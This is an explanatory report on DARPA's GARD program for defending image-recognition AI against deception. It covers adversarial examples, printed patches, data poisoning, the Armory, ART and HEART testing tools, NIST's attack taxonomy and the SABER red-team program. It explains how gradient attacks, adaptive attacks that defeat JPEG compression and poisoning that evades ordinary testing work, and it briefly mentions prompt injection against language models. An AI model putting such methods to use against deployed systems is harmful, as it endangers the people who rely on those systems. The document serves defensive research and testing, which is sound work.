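# What DARPA's GARD Program Left Behind for AI Robustness, Security and Safety

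## What was GARD, and what had it produced when it ended?

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. DARPA announced the program in February 2019, planned to start work that December, and ended it in 2024. GARD paid universities and companies to find ways to protect machine learning systems, mostly systems that interpret images, from people trying to fool them.

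DARPA's launch announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives the standard example of such deception. Small changes to the surface of a stop sign cause a self-driving car's software to mistake it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a human driver can still read it easily.

### How the attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. If the attacker alters only the input and leaves the finished model alone, this is an evasion attack. Much of the research on images uses a strict version of the problem, in which the attacker may change every pixel but only slightly. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the model, and L for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change d that solves:

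maximize L(f(x + d), y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i

A common limit is e = 8/255. Digital images store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At this limit, each value can change by at most 8, about 3% of the range, which most viewers would not notice. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Such small shifts matter because there are many of them and they all raise the loss. For each pixel value, the gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For small changes, the total rise in loss is roughly the sum of gᵢ × dᵢ. The attacker makes this as large as possible by moving every value the full distance e in the direction that raises the loss, which gives a total rise of e times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A color photograph of 300 by 300 pixels holds 270,000 values. Suppose the average |gᵢ| is 0.0001. The loss then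 rises by 8/255 × 270,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.85. With the usual loss function, that cuts the model's probability for the correct label from 90% to about 39%. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) ran a 12-step attack on six photographs, five of which a standard image classifier had labeled correctly. At a limit of 8/255, the classifier got none right. When they printed the altered images and photographed the printouts with a phone, the classifier got three right, because the printer and camera had distorted the attack's pattern.

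An attacker has to know the model's internals to compute gradients, so this is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A blind attacker can do neither, and has to build the attack on another model and hope it transfers. The threat model consists of such assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change.

Outside the laboratory, few attackers can edit the pixels inside someone else's camera. An adversarial patch doesn't require that access. It is a printed pattern that makes a vision model miss or mislabel an object in view, and it can be as conspicuous as necessary if it covers only a small part of the scene. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data before the model trains on it. For example, an attacker could add pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker, all labeled as speed limit signs, and later put yellow stickers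 on real stop signs to make the model misread them.

The best-known defense is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer runs the attack against the current model, then trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. Unlike most defenses, this works against any attack within the chosen limit. But it is slow, and training against faint changes to every pixel doesn't guarantee protection against a sticker that completely changes a few pixels.

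### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes a field in which defenses worked only against the attacks they were built to stop, researchers tested them with simplistic measures that had little to do with security, and nobody had a good theory of why models were vulnerable.

There was solid evidence for the first two complaints. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the defenses at one leading conference that year. Nine of them addressed white-box attackers and were not certified, meaning that they had no mathematical guarantee. Adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defense under test, broke six of the nine completely, reducing accuracy to about zero, and a seventh in part. Many of the broken defenses had only hidden the gradient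 from standard attacks, so the original tests had measured the weakness of those attacks.

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Teams in the first would develop theory and defenses, and a single team in the second would build a testbed to test those defenses. No organization could win work in both areas, so that no team would evaluate its own defenses. DARPA planned three phases over 48 months. Every defense team had to work on still images and either audio or video, and each phase was to include at least one test in the physical world.

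Two restrictions in the solicitation matter for judging the results. Because GARD was basic research, DARPA ruled out attacks on military systems and work with military datasets, so any military use would need further work. DARPA also limited the program to published attacks. The testbed team could adapt these to its scenarios, but the defense teams were not to invent new ones. This second restriction is hard to reconcile with the lesson of 2018. Published attacks can reveal that a defense fails, but a defense that withstands them may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

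DARPA also set numerical targets. Let N be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new GARD defense. The two main scores were:

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defense = (M − P) / (B − P)

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
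|---|---|---|---|
| Share recovered, all inputs | over 0.3 | over 0.7 | over 0.95 |
| Improvement, images | over 1.3 | over 2 | over 3 |
| Improvement, sound and video | over 1.3 | over 10 | over 100 |

If an image model is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack, a defense would have to bring its accuracy under attack above 86% to meet the final target for recovery. That was very ambitious for 2019. The final target for sound and video, which was to beat the existing defense by a factor of 100, is slightly odd. Even a defense that recovered all the lost accuracy could meet it only if the existing one recovered less than 1%.

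It is unclear whether the teams met these targets, because DARPA appears to have published no final report and no public scores against them have turned up. DARPA's *GARD* page lists software, data and training materials instead.

### The people and the teams

Hava Siegelmann managed GARD at its launch. Bruce Draper, a computer vision professor at Colorado State University, said in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems* that he took over shortly before the work started, after the previous manager left DARPA unexpectedly. By spring 2024, another DARPA program manager, Alvaro Velasquez, was describing GARD's aims to the press, according to ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024).

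About two years into the work, Draper told Federal News Network that GARD had 13 teams, and the count in the 2023 podcast was about 15 partners. Universities did most of the research on defenses, while companies and nonprofits did most of the work on testing. On one defense team, Intel was the prime contractor and worked with the Georgia Institute of Technology on a four-year project on object detection, which means finding and labeling the things in a scene. Their idea was to exploit coherence. Objects in real scenes follow certain patterns in space, time and meaning, and a deceptive input may break those patterns.

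### The four public resources

In December 2021, DARPA announced four publicly available resources developed by researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research (DARPA, 2021).

Armory, from the contractor Two Six Technologies, is the testbed. A user specifies a test in a configuration file, and Armory runs it inside a container, a sealed software environment that another team can reproduce on its own machines. According to the project documentation copied in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, every attack and defense follows one standard format, so a tester can swap one for another without changing the rest of the experiment. The documentation also cites a DARPA contract, which makes Armory the clearest example of something that exists because of GARD.

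The standard format comes from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library of attacks and defenses. Draper described ART as a tool for developers who build AI systems and Armory as a tool for people who test them. IBM had started ART as an open-source project before GARD began, and DARPA acknowledged in its announcement that the toolbox came from outside the program. GARD added to the library and "made it better," as Draper put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

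Google Research contributed a self-study set of deliberately flawed defenses, which DARPA called "test dummies." Each one represents a common idea for a defense, and the student has to find out how it fails. This partly addressed the problem with published attacks, since it taught people to break defenses themselves, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018. Software can't easily replace that skill, because each new defense needs its own attack.

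APRICOT, the last of the four, is a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches. The announcement presents it as a product of GARD researchers, but a team at the nonprofit research organization MITRE collected the photographs in the summer of 2019, months before GARD's planned start. The acknowledgments in *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) do not mention the program. GARD distributed the dataset and built on it, but it is unclear whether GARD paid to create it.

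### What the experiments found

The APRICOT patches cause a detector to report objects that are not there. To make one, the researchers started with a blank design and repeatedly adjusted it to increase a detector's confidence that, for example, an apple was present. At every step they pasted the patch into random images at a random position, size and rotation, so that the pattern would work on average across many views. They made 60 patches, covering ten kinds of object, two shapes (circle and square) and three detectors. Then 20 volunteers photographed the patches in public places with their phones, choosing their own distances and angles. They took 1,011 photographs, in which the patch typically fills about 2% of the picture.

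Braunegg and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the detector reported an object at roughly the patch's location with a confidence above 0.30. They kept a separate count of targeted successes, where the detector reported the very object that the attacker had chosen. The best-known of the detectors, Faster R-CNN, fared as follows against patches designed for it:

| Patches against Faster R-CNN | Pasted in digitally | Photographed in the world |
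|---|---|---|
| Detector reports any object | 89% | 43% |
| Detector reports the chosen object | 50% | 17% |

The attack loses at least half its strength in the real world. When the patches were designed for a different detector, the targeted attack's success rate in the photographs ranged from zero to 14%. An attacker who only wants to cause confusion still has decent odds, though, and it is dangerous for a car to brake for any imaginary object.

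The team also trained a patch detector on synthetic pictures. It found 98% of the patches in the test photographs, but so did a control version trained on patches of random noise. The detector had probably learned to notice colorful, busy squares and circles, and very little about attacks themselves. Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker could likely get past it by making patches that look more like ordinary scenery. The dataset did prove useful to other researchers. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches and used the photographs to test a defense that finds and removes patches.

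Xu and colleagues, most of them at Intel, later showed how inconspicuous a patch can be. Their paper cites DARPA support under the number of the GARD solicitation. It uses the setup of the program's seventh evaluation, which had 20 street scenes from a driving simulator and a detector that came with Armory. GARD's testers had pasted the patches into finished images, but Xu and colleagues had the simulator draw them as part of each scene, under the same lighting and weather. They scored the detector by average precision, which falls when it misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

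With a harmless painting in the patch area, the detector scored 43.29%. An ordinary attack with no limit on pixel changes, using settings from Armory's own example, lowered the score only to 38.73% once the simulator had drawn the patch. The researchers then changed the attack to measure the loss on the scene as the simulator drew it, using a much simpler drawing program only to estimate the gradient. With this method, changes to the painting of at most 8/255 lowered the score to 4.22%, and unlimited changes lowered it to zero.

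Xu and colleagues tested their patches in twenty simulated scenes, not on real roads, and did not try them against a patch detector. Still, a defense that looks for garish squares would seem to have little to detect when the square looks like an ordinary painting. The result also matters for GARD's own testing, since the same attack settings could look nearly harmless or devastating depending on how the attacker handled the rendering.

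### How it ended

In 2024, officials and researchers described the state of the field differently. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both patches and noise patterns. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported his remark without any figures. His description may be accurate, but even the best defenses were still weak. In *Yet Another Broken Defense*, Carlini counts more than 30 published defenses that he had broken. Xu and colleagues wrote that no computationally efficient defense was in wide use, and that the ones with some success required at least ten times as much computation for training or operation.

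In the 2023 podcast, Draper expected no single defense to stay perfect forever and conceded that theory still lagged behind practice. Draper hoped a community of volunteers and companies would keep improving the tools after DARPA left.

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025. During fiscal 2024, it planned to pass the program's results to other parts of the department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

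## Who took over GARD's software, and is it still maintained?

In March 2024, DARPA's Matt Turek said at a Center for Strategic and International Studies event that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon had set up CDAO in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. Turek called the office a natural partner because it could spread a tool across the department and customize it for military needs. But in the remarks that DefenseScoop quoted, he did not name any tools or users.

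CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide deck from February 2024, lists Armory and ART among the 11 tools of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO program that builds software for testing AI models. JATIC was meant to make existing research software mature and simple enough for military testers, many of whom knew little about AI. It covered only the testing of models, not whole weapon systems or their operators, and began with image classification and object detection, a scope that suited GARD's tools well. Martin (2025), in *Breaking Down the DOD’s Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25*, describes JATIC's planned work on adversarial attacks as "building upon DARPA's GARD program."

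### From Armory to armory-library

Of GARD's software, Armory has the most clearly documented history. In 2023, Two Six Technologies made a direct copy of it for JATIC, expecting the copy to diverge radically from the original. It soon did, according to the company's *Armory open-source strategy*, a memo to JATIC's leaders. The company kept the copy on a closed server at first because CDAO had not decided how JATIC should handle open-source software.

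Other JATIC contractors needed to install the new version, so Two Six published it under a temporary name, charmory. The last version on the *charmory* page of PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, is 23.9, which means September 2023 in the company's numbering. Two Six then gave the package a permanent name, armory-library, and made it the official next release of Armory. The first armory-library release to use the new numbering came out in October 2023, according to piwheels' *armory-library*.

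GARD's own version continued alongside it for a while. Two Six had expected the 0.18 series to be the last, but Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists version 0.19.0 in October 2023, for GARD's eighth evaluation, followed by two small fixes. In 2024 Two Six archived the original repository, so people can still read the code but nobody develops it.

The funding credits also show a real transition, in which the same company went on developing GARD's code with a new customer's money. The charmory page credits only a DARPA contract, while the armory-library page credits that contract and an Army contract for JATIC.

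The successor does less than the original, though. GARD's Armory could test poisoning attacks, speech recognition and object tracking in video. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, the successor covers only evasion attacks, with image classification and object detection as the example tasks, and poisoning is left for future releases. But armory-library is easier to fit into other software. Testers call it from their own Python programs and get separate scores for normal data, attacked data, and attacked data with a defense in place.

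### ART and HEART

ART never belonged to GARD. IBM published version 1.0 in 2019 and donated the project to the Linux Foundation's AI branch in 2020. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, the library covers evasion and poisoning, as well as two threats to confidentiality: extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (learning private facts about its training data).

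According to Armory's release log, Two Six repeatedly moved Armory to newer versions of ART during the GARD evaluations. One upgrade, to ART 1.10.3, brought in an improved attack on video tracking, which GARD was testing at the time. GARD was at least a demanding user that helped improve ART, but it is unclear how much of the library DARPA paid for.

For JATIC, IBM then built the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART). IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes it as a curated subset of ART for Defense Department testers. IBM chose attacks that differ in whether they could work in the physical world, how they change the input, and how much the attacker knows about the model. IBM also added guides, records of how each assessment was made, and an interface for people who write little code. According to IBM's *Patch Attack* guide, ART can apply patches to images and video,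 but HEART can apply them only to images.

HEART therefore owes less to GARD than armory-library does.

### How the tools exchange data

Seven organizations developed the 11 tools on CDAO's list. Without a common format, a tester who wanted to combine them would have to write translation code for every pair. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE’s Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* describes the laboratory's solution, a shared interface called MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering).

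MAITE specifies the inputs and outputs of four kinds of component. A dataset supplies each image with its correct answer and any notes about it. A model takes images and returns predictions. A metric compares the predictions with the correct answers. An augmentation changes the images before the model receives them. A tester passes the components to a single command, "evaluate," which runs the test and returns the score.

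HEART treats an attack as an augmentation. Kitware's *JATIC Interoperability* describes the same approach in the company's Natural Robustness Toolkit, which simulates the disturbances that real cameras and sensors produce. A tester can therefore replace a deliberate attack with an ordinary sensor fault without changing the rest of the test. Armory already let GARD's teams swap attacks and defenses in a similar way, but no public document traces MAITE's design to GARD.

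### One HEART evaluation, step by step

IBM's *DoD Tutorial*, in which DoD stands for "drone object detection," shows how this works in practice. It follows Amelia, a fictional Defense Department test engineer who wants to know whether an attacker could fool a drone's detector.

Amelia takes five street photographs from a public collection of drone images, resizes them to 800 by 800 pixels, and loads a standard pretrained detector. She scores the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its box and the reference box share at least half of their combined area.

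To use this metric, Amelia needs to know what is in the photographs. She runs the detector on the clean photographs and treats every detection with a confidence above 0.9 as the truth, rather than using labels from human annotators. She then scores the detector against its own answers and gets a perfect 1. IBM presents this as confirmation that the model works properly, but the result could hardly have been different. If the detector missed a truck in a clean photograph, the score would not change.

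Amelia attacks the detector with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that normally takes many small steps. She limits the change in each pixel value to 0.03, or roughly 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, IBM has her take only one step of size 0.01, so no pixel value changes by more than a third of the limit. Even against this weak version of the attack, the detector misses many objects and labels some signs and trucks as snowboards.

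As a defense, Amelia compresses each image as a JPEG at quality 25 out of 100. This discards fine detail, which can include much of the attack's pattern.

**What comes out.** IBM reports these scores:

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs, no defense | 1 |
| Attacked photographs, no defense | 0.085 |
| Attacked photographs, JPEG compression | 0.274 |

At face value, the defense recovers (0.274 − 0.085) / (1 − 0.085), or about 21%, of the performance lost to the attack. This is below even GARD's first-phase target of 30%.

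But the two scores may not be comparable. After the first attack, the published code replaces the stored detections from the clean photographs with detections from the attacked ones. It later uses the stored detections as the correct answers for the defended test. Anyone who runs the steps in order therefore compares the defended detector with the mistakes of the undefended one. In that case, the rise from 0.085 to 0.274 doesn't measure an improvement, because the two scores are based on different reference answers.

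The attack is also too weak to test the defense properly. Amelia computes it against the undefended detector because the gradient can't pass back through the compression step, as IBM acknowledges. Athalye and colleagues had found a way around this problem by 2018. The attacker runs the compression as usual to get the model's answer, then ignores it when computing the gradient. They used this technique to break several defenses, including JPEG compression. At best, then, Amelia's score measures how the defense performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it. She also never scores the defended detector on clean photographs, so she can't tell how much the compression lowers accuracy without an attack.

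Finally, Amelia tries an adversarial patch, expecting compression to do little to a strong pattern in one small area. The patch covers less than half a percent of one photograph. IBM gives no score for this test and relies on a picture in which some of the detector's boxes have disappeared. The published code can't show the patch's effect, because it draws the boxes the detector found in the clean photograph and never runs the detector on the patched one.

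IBM says it uses so few photographs to save computing time, and it warns at the end of the tutorial that JPEG compression is not a certified defense. But these errors matter more here than in a tutorial for specialists. CDAO wanted its guidance to take testers without AI expertise 80–90% of the way to a solution, and such testers are likely to copy the example. A useful test of a real drone would need human labels, many more images, attacks of several strengths, and an attack designed against the defense.

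### Which tools are still maintained?

The table combines Ecosyste.ms' records for Armory, the ART figures on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, and the versions of HEART and MAITE covered by IBM's and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's documentation in mid-2026.

| Tool | Newest known version | State |
|---|---|---|
| GARD's Armory | 0.19.2 | Archived in 2024 |
| armory-library | 24.6.1 (June 2024) | Open; code last changed in July 2025 |
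| ART | 1.20.1 (July 2025) | Open; code last changed in December 2025 |
| HEART | 0.7.0 | Current documentation in July 2026 |
| MAITE | 0.8.2 | Current documentation in June 2026 |

Two Six had promised JATIC's contractors a new version of Armory every quarter. It released them on schedule until June 2024, but piwheels listed nothing newer in October 2025. Development continued more slowly, with three programmers making 73 changes in the year to July 2025. These all came after the last release, so people who install the standard package don't get them.

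ART is far more popular than armory-library. It had 27,716 downloads in 30 days in mid-2026 and 1.9 million in total, whereas armory-library had 61 in a month in the summer of 2025. Automated systems account for some of ART's downloads, so it has fewer users than downloads. Many of those users would probably be using it even if GARD had never existed.

Work on ART seems to have paused, however. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* dates the last change to December 12, 2025, and OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* found no newer one on June 9, 2026. The pause is a concern because ART has a security flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, the flaw affects versions up to 1.20.1, the newest known version. The flaw is in a component that works with Kubeflow, a system for running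 machine learning jobs on clusters of computers. The component loads model files without restricting them to plain numerical weights, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the tester's machine. Testers often have to load models that other people built, but those who don't use this component should be safe from the flaw.

None of these tools appears to offer much for language models. HEART works on images, and the MAITE interfaces that it and Kitware's toolkit use are for image classification and object detection. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that version of ART added newer object detectors and a new robustness score, but no feature for language models. CDAO planned benchmarks for large language models in fiscal 2025, but Martin lists them separately from JATIC.

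### What became of JATIC?

JATIC outlived GARD. The only public statement of how long it will be funded is in OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*, which gives the funding period as fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2029. OpenTeams was close to the program, since its Checkmaite began as a single interface for all of JATIC's tools, but its statement is less authoritative than a budget document. Martin puts CDAO's fiscal 2025 funding at $139.9 million and gives no separate figure for JATIC. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* reports a one-year, $2.2 million award for the program's second phase, to continue work on two toolkits that did not come from GARD.

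CDAO, the office that houses JATIC, lost several senior officials in 2025, including a former acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, DefenseScoop reported. That August, the deputy secretary of defense placed CDAO under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). CDAO's *Analytic Tools* page still listed JATIC in July 2026, so the program survived the move.

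On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programs would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The announcement mentions two of the office's larger digital programs but not JATIC. The office also moved its public material to a new website, and experts have since urged it to publish more, as CDAO did, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). JATIC is probably still running, but it is unclear how much funding it has or whether any still goes to Armory and HEART.

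### Who uses the tools?

Anyone can download armory-library, HEART and ART, but their adoption is much harder to establish. No public document appears to name a military unit or weapons program that has used armory-library or HEART. After the first phase of JATIC, Kitware still described wider adoption across the department and transition to more operational settings as goals.

Armory-library's public record is good evidence that few people outside the Pentagon use it. By mid-2025, five people had filed all 117 of its bug reports and requests, and at least four of them were its own developers. Only one other published package depended on it. These figures are poor evidence about use inside the Pentagon, because JATIC runs its own server where people with government email addresses can get the tools, and Two Six planned to keep any problems reported there off the public site.

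The most direct claim from industry comes from Intel, which led one of GARD's defense teams. Intel's *Security in AI* demonstrates simulation toolkits developed under GARD and recommends them to developers who want to test models before using them where safety or security is at stake. Simulation suits this kind of testing because developers can try an adversarial patch under many kinds of light and weather without printing it. But Intel's page names no customer, product or deployment.

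To prove that GARD's software improved a fielded system, a team would have to use one of these tools to find a weakness, fix it, and show that the fix withstood a new attack designed against it. A list of users wouldn't be enough. Nobody seems to have published such a case. Secrecy may be part of the reason, because the armed forces have little incentive to reveal how someone could blind their drones. It could also be that hardly anyone used the tools, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

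## Did GARD shape NIST's attack taxonomy and later Pentagon testing?

GARD could have influenced the government even if few people ever ran its software. One obvious place to look is the attack taxonomy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. The other is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), the program DARPA announced in January 2025 to test how well attacks on AI work against real military machines. Both have a lot in common with GARD, but no public document seems to show that GARD shaped either.

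### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST's taxonomy gives researchers, companies and agencies common names for attacks on machine learning. It is voluntary, but NIST intends it to inform later standards.

The first version of NIST's taxonomy, an October 2019 draft titled *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), divided the field into attacks, defenses and consequences. It described each attack by its target, its technique and the attacker's knowledge. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of what the attacker intended. The draft separated the two because the outcome also depends on the defenses and may not be what the attacker wanted. For example, someone who wants a car to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign may only make the software less confident that it sees a stop sign.

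NIST withdrew this draft in March 2023 and replaced it with the draft of a new edition. When NIST finished that edition in January 2024, it had split the taxonomy into predictive AI, such as a system that labels objects in a picture, and generative AI, such as a chatbot. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), keeps the split.

Companies now build language models into search engines and programming tools, and let some of them act on a user's behalf. Developers have also added safeguards against misuse. An attacker can write a prompt that gets around these safeguards, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read later. A scheme designed mainly around misread images doesn't classify either attack well. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list four goals for attackers of generative AI: making the system unavailable, making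 its output wrong, extracting private information, and misuse. The first three also apply to predictive AI.

The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The table applies both versions to one case, a sticker that makes a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker in this case knows everything about the model.

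| | 2019 draft | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| System | Supervised learning model | Predictive AI |
| Stage | Testing (use of the finished model) | Deployment |
| Technique | Evasion | Evasion |
| What the attacker controls | Physical input to the sensor | Testing data |
| Knowledge | White box | White box |
| Result or goal | Integrity violation | Integrity violation |

For an attack like this, the labels barely changed in more than five years. The treatment of defenses changed much more. In 2019, the list of ways to make models more robust included gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients less useful to an attacker. Tabassi and colleagues did warn that an attacker could get around it by training a substitute model. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues were describing a field with a history of testing defenses against weak attacks, only for stronger ones to break them. They considered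 three approaches most promising:

- adversarial training
- randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, and so provides a certified defense against small changes
- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a model's output but requires a lot of computation

They also wanted researchers to test every new defense with strong adaptive attacks.

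NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year, but in January 2026 it was still citing the 2025 edition in a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

### Is there any trace of GARD in the taxonomy?

GARD could not have had much influence on the 2019 draft, which NIST released on October 30, before work on GARD was due to start. Tabassi and colleagues do not mention GARD or DARPA. They built the draft from more than a dozen earlier papers found through keyword searches, and their five main sources all date from 2018.

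MITRE is a more promising lead. Four of the draft's five authors worked there, as did ten of its reviewers, and MITRE was also one of GARD's research organizations. At least one of those reviewers, Keith Manville, also co-wrote the paper on APRICOT, the collection of patch photographs that GARD later distributed. But those photographs predate GARD's work too. The overlap suggests that NIST and DARPA drew on the same pool of experts at MITRE, but it is weak evidence that anything passed from GARD to NIST.

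Even that connection was gone by 2025. The current edition has six authors, who came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. They say they relied on the literature, conversations with experts and their own research, and they do not mention GARD in their acknowledgments. Some of those experts may have worked on the program, but NIST does not identify them.

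If GARD had an effect, it was most likely through the research it funded. It supported university work on evasion and poisoning for about four years, and some of the more than 400 works that Vassilev and colleagues cite probably received GARD funding. GARD would then be one contributor to a literature in which Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Showing that GARD shaped the taxonomy itself would require finding a category, a definition or a piece of advice that came from the program.

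The best candidate for GARD's influence on NIST's taxonomy is the advice to test defenses with adaptive attacks, since DARPA started GARD partly because so many defenses had been tested badly. But this advice is older than GARD. Vassilev and colleagues take it from researchers who repeatedly broke published defenses, including Athalye and colleagues, who published in 2018. DARPA seems to have learned it from the same researchers.

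The 2025 edition mistakenly credits DARPA with TrojAI, a program to detect hidden triggers that attackers have planted in models. TrojAI belongs to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and was separate from GARD.

### What did the Pentagon's testers know about GARD?

The Pentagon's operational test office oversees trials of new weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2022, while GARD was still running, the office posted a notice on its website that listed the program's four public resources and encouraged researchers to use them. The notice does not mention any test in which the office used Armory, ART or the other resources.

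Three years later, DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists the same test office first among the organizations that DARPA hoped would take up SABER's results. The others are US Cyber Command and an Army office that handles simulation and training. If GARD's methods reached SABER through the test office, nobody has published a record of it.

### Why DARPA wanted field tests

On January 17, 2025, DARPA's *Request for Information* (2025) asked companies and universities for tools to find weaknesses in military AI systems. DARPA named the program twelve days later, in *Future Program* (2025). It planned to build a model red team that could attack ground vehicles and aircraft that the military might deploy within one to three years.

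DARPA made its full argument for the program in the solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Researchers had shown many ways to fool AI models, but mostly in controlled settings that gave the attacker two large advantages. They often assumed that the attacker already had the model's weights, without asking how anyone would steal them from a military system. They also tended to let the attacker control the input exactly, whereas a real patch has to work despite the vehicle's movement, changing light, rain and the camera's own processing. DARPA concluded that earlier research had set an upper limit on how well these attacks might work, and that nobody knew how close an attacker could get to it on a battlefield.

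The APRICOT photographs support much of this, since the patches worked far less well in them than when pasted in digitally. However, Xu and colleagues later made a weak attack highly effective by adapting it to how a simulator rendered the scene. A weak result in realistic conditions may therefore just mean that the attacker hasn't adapted to them yet.

Laboratory results also probably do not set an upper limit on the total danger, though they may for a single patch or noise pattern. An enemy could combine a patch with hacking, jamming or poisoned training data, which most laboratory tests leave out. Bastian (2025), an Army officer and SABER's manager, made this point in a presentation with the same title as the solicitation. He marked eight places where an attacker could interfere with a system, from the sensors and the training database to the finished model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency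 Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he complained that security work had been "overly focused on the model."

That criticism fits GARD fairly well, though DARPA required some physical tests. Because military systems were off limits, GARD could not have answered the question SABER addresses.

### The ground-vehicle and drone exercises

SABER has two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain to a destination. The vehicle is likely to have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Having several sensors makes the vehicle harder to attack, because fooling one may not be enough. In the second exercise, the red team tries to make small helicopter-style drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The drones are likely to rely on cameras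 alone.

Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team may use only existing tools, which should directly measure how well those tools work outside the laboratory. The attacks in ART would be natural ones to try, but DARPA has not said which tools the red team would use.

The attacks have to work through the AI. The red team may hack into the vehicle to change the model's weights, but it may not hack the steering directly. The solicitation also suggests poisoning a database so that the model performs worse in one environment but still does well on the military's test ranges. This attack would be especially dangerous because ordinary testing would miss it.

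According to the solicitation, the red team would get no passwords or model weights in advance. DARPA later said it would test several levels of access: white-box, gray-box (partial knowledge), black-box and "hidden-box," which apparently means almost no access. Comparing the results would show how much the usual laboratory assumptions exaggerate an attacker's chances.

### How DARPA scores the red team

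DARPA combines damage, time and cost in a single score for the red team's effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises. A better red team gets a higher score. DARPA wants the score to rise 10% above the first experiment's result by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth.

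Suppose the three weights are equal. In the first experiment, an attack slows a vehicle from 10 mph to 8 mph, so P is 0.8, and T and C are both 0.5. The score is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which makes the final target about 2.33. If time and cost stay the same, the red team has to slow the vehicle to just under 3 mph to reach it. But the team could also reach the target by cutting T and C to about 0.24 each, with the vehicle still going 8 mph.

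Cheaper and faster attacks are a real military concern, so it is reasonable to reward them. But a 40% increase would not necessarily mean that the red team had learned to do more damage, so readers would need to see P separately to judge how vulnerable the vehicle is. Bastian's slides also describe the inverse of the score as a proxy for security risk. This seems backwards, because the inverse falls as attacks become cheaper, faster and more damaging, which is when the risk is highest.

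### Contracts and results

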